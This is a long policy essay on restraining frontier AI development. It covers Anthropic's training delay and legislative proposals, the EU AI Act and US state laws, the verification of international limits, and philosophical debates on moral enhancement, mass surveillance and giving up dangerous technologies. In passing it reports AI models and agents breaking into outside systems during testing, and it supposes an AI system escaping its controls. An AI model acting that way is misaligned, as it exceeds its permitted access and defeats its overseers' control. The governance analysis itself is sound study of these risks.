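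Caution learned in this way can be sincere, but it comes too late if the first serious accident is irreversible. Amodei himself warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The companies also reacted differently. KTVU reports that the break-ins by Google's model happened in May, but Google disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

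The case for real restraint rests mostly on Mythos and the training delay, because no particular incident forced Anthropic to act and it could not count on rivals to follow. Both required sacrifices, which is evidence against the claim that AI companies never hold back. But they lasted weeks or months, when Anthropic was strong enough to raise a record sum from investors. They are weak evidence of what it would do if it were falling behind, and its February policy suggests it would then be less willing to pause.

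Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, but Amodei wants the law to impose one of 60 to 90 days. This difference suggests that Anthropic may be in an assurance game, willing to restrain itself a little alone and much more if its rivals must do the same. It may also be asking for the law only because Congress is unlikely to pass it soon.

Amodei has said he will extend the training delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. An extension would be harder to dismiss as publicity, especially if Google kept releasing models. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, outsiders will have little way of knowing whether its safeguards were ready or it had decided that waiting longer would hurt its business too much.

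## What can binding rules for AI add to promises?

No American law requires Anthropic to get permission before training a model, so it can start training its next one in January whether or not its safeguards are ready. Dario Amodei wants to change that. He argues that the public is in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An Axios article on the news site Ya Libnan quotes his conclusion that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

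A law would add little if it only repeated what companies already promise. It can supply what promises lack if it passes four tests:

1. It puts the same duty on every rival. A company that slows down alone from a tie loses ground without making anyone safer.
2. It lets outsiders check. Otherwise a company can speed up in secret.
3. It makes a breach cost more than the company gains, after allowing for the chance that nobody punishes it.
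4. Someone other than the companies writes it. When companies wrote their own limits, they used phrases such as "as appropriate", and some weakened the limits later.

### Laws in force or due

The table applies these tests to three laws.

| Law | Who must comply | Outside check | Largest fine | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more | The company, but the Commission can object |
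| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | A state office receives incident reports, and the law protects whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies | A new state office receives reports | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | The company |

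California's law gives legal force to a company's own promises. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a fine, which nobody could do when a company ignored its commitments to the White House. But the company writes the framework and can change it by publishing the new version with its reasons for the change.

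SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. To comply with the law, Anthropic had written a framework separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that a company can submit one document to satisfy the law and follow another in practice.

New York's law imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which passed in 2026, does better on the second test because it requires annual independent audits. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as the experiment with polluting plants in Gujarat showed.

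The European law is the strongest of these. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. That is a large gap, because models can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

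The fines differ even more than the duties. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate the company takes in $1 million, California's largest fine for a single violation, about every eight minutes. The European maximum would be almost $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. (In practice it would be lower, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover.)

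Suppose a company of this size can skip a required test and release a model that brings in a tenth of its revenue a month early. The early release is worth about $540 million in sales. The European fine would deter the company if the chance of having to pay it were more than 28%. Even a certain fine in California would not deter the company unless the state could prove more than 500 separate violations.

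There is little enforcement to judge these laws by. The Axios article found "no real enforcement" in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. But by then the Commission had held its powers for less than four months, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

### Power to stop a model before training

Anthropic used to support laws that mainly required companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers, and wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model.

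His November essay extends this idea from releasing models to training them. Common Dreams summarises its five proposals for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it judged unsafe.
- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
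- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

On the third test, the power to block models makes this plan much stronger than the state laws. A company can pay a $1 million fine and keep nearly everything it gained from a breach, but it gains nothing from rushing a model it cannot release. Blocking also works before any harm occurs, whereas a fine may come too late. Amodei would keep companies liable, as they are now, for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new rules. He does not think liability is enough by itself, and a company could not pay damages larger than its worth.

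The second test may be the plan's weak point. The leading companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, so thezvi asks what would give the legal tests any force. A waiting period would be particularly hard to check from outside, because a company can use a model to help design its successor without releasing it.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Duties could therefore vary between states, but every company covered by the federal law would have to meet the federal minimum.

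The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the government's approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A company that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

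On paper the bill passes all four tests, but much depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Some existing systems might fall under the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, a capability that would be hard to test safely.

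Severe penalties could also lack credibility. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public, and many savers now own part of it through index funds. A government that had threatened to dissolve such a company might decide, when the time came, that the damage was too great, just as a government that had promised not to rescue flood victims might rescue them after a flood. Prison sentences for executives may be more credible, because a court can impose them without destroying the company.

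The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it. Democrats won the Senate in November, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

Companies could agree on common rules without waiting for Congress. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks all frontier laboratories to negotiate a shared framework for pacing AI development that third parties can verify. It describes the framework as a supplement to government action, because AI may advance faster than governments can respond. If every laboratory joined, the framework would pass the first two tests, but the companies would still be writing their own rules and would need to agree on a penalty for breaking them. Competitors who agree to slow down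 may also break antitrust law, which is why Amodei has asked for limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence fail the second and third tests. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits come with no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them.

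### Capture and fixed costs

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argues that the largest laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but that these costs make no sense for the many small models that businesses build for their own use. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 2% of it on compliance, and one with revenue of $65 billion would spend 0.015%.

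Anthropic's framework from June addresses part of this objection. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A business that adapts a small model would be exempt, as would a start-up until it became large. However, exempting small developers carries a risk, because people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

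Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the checking would fall to organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, which would end up controlling the whole industry. Such ties do not prove that an evaluator is biased, but they are a good reason to keep companies from choosing their own evaluators. A regulator could assign and pay them instead, as in the Gujarat experiment.

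Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, says that Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill. Common Dreams describes it as an industry draft from October that would override some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. If that description of the draft is correct, Anthropic lobbied for a weaker law than it said it wanted.

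Sacks fears strict rules that keep out competitors, but this would be the opposite kind of capture, in which an industry obtains weak rules. Amodei has since promised to make legislation based on his five principles a top priority. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

### Rules that date quickly

Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma: people cannot easily foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For AI, one form of this problem is deciding which models a rule should cover. Many laws decide this by the amount of computation used in training. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. A model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take about 0.6 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵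 would no longer cover it, though it would be just as dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. So they would regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. A company would then remain under supervision whatever it built next. This approach could miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous system, so it probably also needs a trigger based on what a system can do. Under Anthropic's framework, thresholds would be reviewed at least once a year and eventually based on capability.

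Updating the thresholds will not help if nobody can tell which models are dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, make this objection to Amodei's plan. They argue that regulators who approve models one at a time cannot reliably judge future dangers, so companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval." AI inspectors have nothing comparable to the century of crashes and known physics that aircraft inspectors can rely on.

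Much depends on what the law requires when the evidence is unclear. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, Westover and Sheffield are probably right. Amodei has suggested checkpoints at which the company would have to produce evidence of safety before going further. This would put the burden of proof on the company, so it couldn't proceed if it was unclear whether the model was safe. But if nobody knew how to produce convincing evidence, a strict checkpoint would amount to the pause that Amodei opposes.

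### Slow down or stop?

Some critics think Amodei's rules would change too little. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after learning that Anthropic's own waiting period would be 14 days.

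Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits, because work with the previous model could continue during each wait. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI likewise told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

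The main reason for pacing AI development is to give safety research time to make higher levels of capability safe. The fog comparison leaves this out, because a driver who slows down still reaches the same cliff, only later. Häggström's conclusion that slowing down only postpones the disaster holds if developers have already gone beyond what safety research can handle, or if that research makes no progress.

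Amodei rejects a pause on AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, it could bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, the disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is, so better treaties will not settle it.

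### Ground lost to China

American rules bind Chinese companies only if they do business in the United States, so even a perfect federal law would fail the first test internationally. President Trump has used this as an argument for lighter regulation. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins."

Amodei's answer is to preserve the American lead by stopping shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and protecting American models from theft and copying. A larger lead would leave more time for caution. If American companies were nine months ahead and rules delayed each generation of models by two months, the companies could build four generations before losing the lead, assuming that Chinese companies kept up their current pace.

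The same measures make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called pacing an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep it out of global governance. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is clearly behind may race even when it is sure the leader will pause. China would have more reason to sign if the agreement gave it something, such as a share in the technology's benefits or access to chips for permitted uses. The United States could then use export controls as a bargaining tool, but only if it were willing to relax them.

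### What states could check

NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants any agreement with authoritarian governments to address secret violations. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which secretly violated a treaty, shows why. AI should be easier to inspect than bacteria in some respects, because building a frontier model from scratch takes a lot of specialised equipment.

Chips are the best starting point. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and later check that they were where their owners said. But inspectors might miss chips that a country had smuggled in or hidden before the agreement, and China increasingly makes its own.

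Large data centres are also hard to conceal, because satellites can photograph their power lines and cooling equipment. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take 29,000 such chips about 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as a small city. But if the computation needed to train a similar model fell by two thirds a year, about 3,200 chips would be enough two years later. A data centre drawing the 4.5 megawatts they need would be much easier to hide among ordinary ones.

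Photographs of a data centre cannot show what the chips inside are doing. To tell whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, inspectors would need records from the chips or access to the building. Either could expose commercial and military secrets. The United States objected to inspections under the biological weapons treaty partly for this reason.

Other violations would leave almost no trace. A better training method can fit in an email, and a thief can carry away a finished model on a few storage drives. A waiting period would be even harder to enforce between countries, because a country could use the same computers to run safety tests or to design the next model. States could therefore verify a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a rule about how they use the models they already have. Such a limit would have to fall over time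 to stay effective, and each reduction would make violations harder to find.

No such inspections are in place. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Such a channel limits nobody's development, and each government decides what to report. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Governments could easily sign such a pact, because hardly any would admit to wanting the opposite. But an inspector cannot measure human control by counting chips, so the pact would need limits that both sides could recognise and check.

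The incident channel could still help the two governments agree about the danger, which they would need to do before agreeing on limits. If an American system escaped its controls and the US government told China how it had happened, Chinese officials would have evidence of a risk their own companies might share. They would also have to believe the report was not a trick to slow them down, which would be easier if their own experts could reproduce the failure.

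## If people cannot be relied on, should we change people, watch them or give up the technology?

A treaty that capped the size of training runs would change the consequences of a breach and who could detect one, but it would leave people as self-interested as before. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that such arrangements can ever be enough, and have proposed changing people, watching everyone, or giving up the most dangerous technologies.

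### Changing people

Moral enhancement means improving people's moral motives. Parents and schools have always attempted it, but in 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu called for research into biomedical methods, such as drugs, brain stimulation and genetic modification. They developed the case in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

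1. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, and it suits modern conditions badly.
2. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
3. Science is giving small groups, and eventually single people, the power to harm millions.
4. Among billions of people, a few will want to use that power unless humanity becomes much more moral.
5. Humanity therefore needs moral enhancement, and if a safe and effective method appears, everyone should have to use it.

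Persson and Savulescu accepted that no such method existed or was likely to exist soon. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* they added that biomedical methods would be used alongside cultural and social measures.

The first premise rests on a mismatch between the conditions in which human dispositions evolved and those we live in now. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu point out that for most of history people knew everyone in their society and could affect only their immediate surroundings. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* lists some of the dispositions that supposedly resulted, such as favoring the near future and caring far more about people close to us than about distant strangers. But *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* cautions that the origin of a disposition does not settle whether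 it is undesirable or can change.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that human morality can change a great deal without biomedical help. In their view, evolution gave people a flexible moral psychology, which becomes more inclusive when they feel safe and more hostile to outsiders when they feel threatened. Institutions that provide security, health and education can therefore widen moral concern. The abolition of slavery is the kind of evidence they use, because it happened far too quickly for human genes to have changed. But abolition took generations, and their theory implies that progress can reverse when people become frightened. A more inclusive society may also still contain someone who wants to kill millions.

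Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, disputes the second premise. Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, and claimed that people can almost never save that many lives in the same few minutes. Harris replies that a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 probably saved the 290 people on board. The example is weaker than it looks, since the passenger could save so many people only because someone else had put them in danger. Defenders also have to stop every attack, since an attacker needs only one success.

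Harris's main objection concerns freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes humans as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must. That is hard to accept as a reason for leaving a mass murderer free to act, because the victims lose their freedom too. His argument about what a drug could target is better. Morality probably needs some strong aversions, such as an aversion to a torturer, and a drug that weakened the aversion behind racism might weaken those as well. Education can distinguish between them, because prejudice usually involves false beliefs that evidence can correct.

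Savulescu and Persson answered Harris with a thought experiment about a "God machine" that would intervene only to stop people from forming gravely immoral intentions. In *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), Sparrow replies that freedom also depends on who holds power over whom. He uses Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could interfere at any moment, and whoever controlled the God machine would hold the same power. Sparrow has no such objection to people medicating themselves, and he notes that Ulysses could have kept himself from steering toward the Sirens by getting too drunk to reach the helm.

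Sparrow also asks why people who misuse existing technologies would use this one well. A government could more easily make its citizens docile than make them good. Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) similarly argues that if people design the programme before anyone has been through it, their moral defects will shape it.

Sparrow concludes that moral enhancement is too dangerous unless citizens are educated and respect rights, in which case it is probably unnecessary. This is a little too simple, since a democracy may run compulsory schooling safely and still fail to cut its emissions. But he also thinks that removing institutional rewards for selfish and short-sighted behaviour would achieve more than any drug, which is plausible for climate change. Even if nobody favoured the near future, climate change would continue as long as each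 country gained by letting others make the cuts. Persson and Savulescu treat this conflict between private and common interest as if it were a weakness in each person.

Another problem with moral enhancement is that improving people on average may do little about a few extremists. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy civilization if they could. Suppose also that a new weapon might require anywhere from one to 100,000 such people, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) equally likely. The chance that 8,000 are enough is log₁₀(8,000) ÷ 5, or 78%. If moral enhancement halved their number, the chance would still be 72%.

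### Watching people

That calculation follows Bostrom's reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck, not careful policy.

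His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. (By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.) The default condition has three features:

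- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, particularly when they affect national security.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

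A black ball could do its damage in several ways:

| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | A few extremists | They want destruction, and it has become easy |
| Type-2a | Nuclear weapons that let the side that strikes first escape retaliation | A few powerful states | Each fears that the other will strike first |
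| Type-2b | Global warming several times as severe as the real one | Very many ordinary people | Each gains a little by adding to it |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Researchers who mean well | They do not foresee the danger |

Type-0 has some basis in fact. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release energy equivalent to 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

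Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. He reaches his conclusion in three steps:

1. Continued technological development will probably produce a black ball sooner or later.
2. People will neither stop developing technology nor become similar enough in their motives to be safe with one.
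3. Only policing and global governance strong enough to end the default condition can therefore give general protection.

Bostrom thinks the first step is an open question, but that nobody should be confident the answer is no. He also does not claim that the conclusion outweighs every objection to surveillance or world government.

To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer when someone behaves suspiciously, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that watching the whole world, at $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1% of its economic output.

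If any one of the 8,000 extremists could destroy civilization alone, the system's chance of missing each one would have to be no more than about one in 800,000 to keep the chance that any of them succeeded below 1%. The system would also catch innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

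One objection is that the people who ran this system would be no more reliable than anyone else. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. Since a black ball might give only days of warning, he considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody might later switch the rest on. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use and showing each party only the information it needs.

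Earlier police states had a crude safeguard of this kind, because surveillance took a lot of people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, and any of them might have refused an order or leaked one. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. That leaves fewer people who can refuse a ruler's orders.

Repression might create some of the extremists it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this possibility after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat Ye Wenjie's father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade the earth. It is reasonable to doubt that the number of extremists would stay the same under total surveillance, though a novel is not evidence of how often repression creates them.

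Whether universal surveillance is worth accepting depends on how the danger of devastation compares with the danger of tyranny. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but raise the chance of a lasting global tyranny from 5% to 15%. It would then be worth having only if devastation were more than 1.25 times as bad as tyranny. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and officials who wanted the power to watch everyone would have a motive to exaggerate the risk of devastation and play down the risk of tyranny.

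Bostrom's argument relies less on individual weakness than Persson and Savulescu's does. A terrorist who spends a year secretly building a weapon has excellent self-control, so we can learn little about him from studies of people who give in to snacks. Bostrom's argument assumes only that people vary widely and that some are malicious. But he must then explain why that variety would not also appear among the people who do the watching.

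### Giving up the technology

In a 1999 talk (*Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*), the computer scientist Bill Joy observed that weapons of mass destruction had often required large facilities or rare knowledge. He expected the powerful technologies of the new century to be small, portable and usable by small groups. The following year, in a *Wired* cover story, he proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, identifies the targets as robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

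The German philosopher Hans Jonas had supplied a principle for such cases in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). When people cannot predict what a technology will do and the stakes are high enough, he argued, they should give the worse forecast priority over the better one. A gambler may risk his own money, but no one is entitled to risk the existence of humanity. Together, Joy's proposal and Jonas's principle suggest this argument:

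1. Some technologies could end humanity, and nobody can rule that out in advance.
2. Where humanity's existence is at stake, the worse forecast should take priority.
3. People cannot be relied on to use such technologies safely once they exist.
4. People should therefore not develop them.

Jonas's principle differs from weighing expected harms against benefits. Suppose a technology would certainly save a million lives but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 800,000 lives, so someone who counted only the living would go ahead. Jonas would refuse, and so would many people who weigh expected losses, if they also counted the future generations who would never be born.

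In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), the philosopher Max More attacks Joy on practical and moral grounds. He compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. Both arguments work only if the recommended choice sacrifices little. But giving up genetic engineering and nanotechnology would also mean losing treatments for diseases that kill enormous numbers of people. As AI Impacts' estimates for vaccine trials suggested, caution can also lead to many deaths.

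This objection does not quite refute Jonas, who could reply that humanity survives even very large numbers of ordinary deaths. But his rule of giving priority to the worse forecast does not help when both using a technology and giving it up could threaten humanity. For example, a society that gave up biotechnology might be unable to stop a natural pandemic, and Bostrom considers a complete end to technological progress an existential catastrophe in itself.

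More's practical objection is that relinquishment requires the restraint that Joy doubts people have. He argues that the six billion people then alive would not all agree to it, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would disarm themselves and leave the technology to everyone else. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade other physicists to keep such work secret. Few would listen unless he explained the danger, but explaining it spread the idea.

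Declining to invent something may take less restraint than owning it and never misusing it, just as a drinker finds it easier to keep no liquor in the house than to leave a full bottle untouched. But inventors, unlike the drinker, often learn which knowledge is dangerous only after they have found it. Relinquishment also has to last, and no one controls it the way a drinker controls his own house, because anyone with a laboratory can end it.

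Narrower limits are more realistic because they require people to give up less and apply to fewer people. Bostrom recommends giving up laser methods of enriching uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly justify making bombs easier to build. He also wants protective technologies to be developed before the dangerous ones they protect against. Ćirković proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another, so that researchers can identify catastrophic technologies ("black balls") before inventing them. A good map would make narrow limits easier to choose, but it would also help malicious people find those technologies. The proposed ban on superintelligent AI is also a narrow limit, and it relies on prosecuting violators rather than on goodwill.

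### Handing restraint to machines

Machines could enforce restraint without getting tired or accepting bribes. The simplest method is to build a limit into the technology. More describes a proposal by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler for tiny machines that would stop working unless someone fed them an ingredient that is rare in nature. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes a more ambitious idea, in which AI "policing agents" watch other AI systems and step in when their behaviour looks too risky. The paper warns that people could abuse these agents, and that harmful behaviour is hard to define in systems nobody fully understands.

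Rivals could also write an agreement as a program that carries out its own penalties. Suppose that laboratories A and B, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each lock away a deposit of P, which the program takes if a monitor reports a breach. The monitor detects a real breach with probability d and raises a false alarm with probability f. Against a rival that holds back, going ahead is worth 5 − dP and holding back is worth 3 − fP, so each laboratory will hold back if

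(d − f) × P > 2.

| Breaches detected (d) | False alarms (f) | Deposit needed (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | More than 2.5 |
| 60% | 20% | More than 5 |

A laboratory that never broke the agreement would still lose its deposit a fifth of the time with the worse monitor. The program can guarantee punishment once the monitor has reported a breach, whereas European finance ministers set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. But the program cannot check whether the report is true, and it makes no exceptions for emergencies that its authors did not foresee.

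If enough people dislike a result, they can override even a program designed to run without them. In 2016 investors put about $150 million of digital currency into The DAO, a fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network and had no managers. An attacker found a flaw in the code and took about a third of the money. Most of the network's users then agreed to rewrite its shared records and give the money back, which may well have been the right decision.

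A program of this kind is a commitment device, so it is only as good as the terms its writers set in advance, and they may have set those terms in their own favour. It also gives power to whoever supplies the monitor's data or can update the program.

### Where better incentives would be enough

In Bostrom's type-2 vulnerabilities, people with ordinary motives do the damage because they gain from it, so the most direct remedy is to change their incentives. Bostrom imagines an action that would ruin civilization if half the world's people took it, and guesses that a gain of perhaps 1% of their income would tempt that many. Doubling people's altruism might raise the gain needed to 2%, but half the world would still take an action worth 3%. A charge of 2.5% of income would reduce that action's gain to 0.5%, which is too little to tempt that many people even if nobody became more altruistic.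 Someone would still have to collect the charge, and every large country would have to impose it.

Incentives can also work between hostile states. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy could not easily find. Each government then expected retaliation if it struck first, and many strategists think this made war less likely, even though neither government had become more trustworthy. The villages Ostrom studied similarly relied on guards and fines rather than on villagers being unusually good.

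Type-1 vulnerabilities are harder, because a penalty cannot deter someone who is willing to die. But an extremist usually needs help from people who have something to lose. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a DNA synthesis machine. A company that might lose its licence has good reason to check its customers, and inspectors would have to watch only a few firms instead of everyone. This approach would not work for a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, because those materials are everywhere.

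Incentives help least in type-0 cases, where nobody knows of a danger to avoid. They can reward researchers for looking for dangers, but legal liability is useless if nobody survives to sue the laboratory.

Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful developers take risks for fear of falling behind. As long as a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips, inspections and penalties can reach everyone able to build one. If the same model later runs on equipment that thousands of people own, or if thieves copy its weights, the danger becomes more like type-1. That would strengthen both the case for watching everyone and the watchers' temptation to abuse their power.
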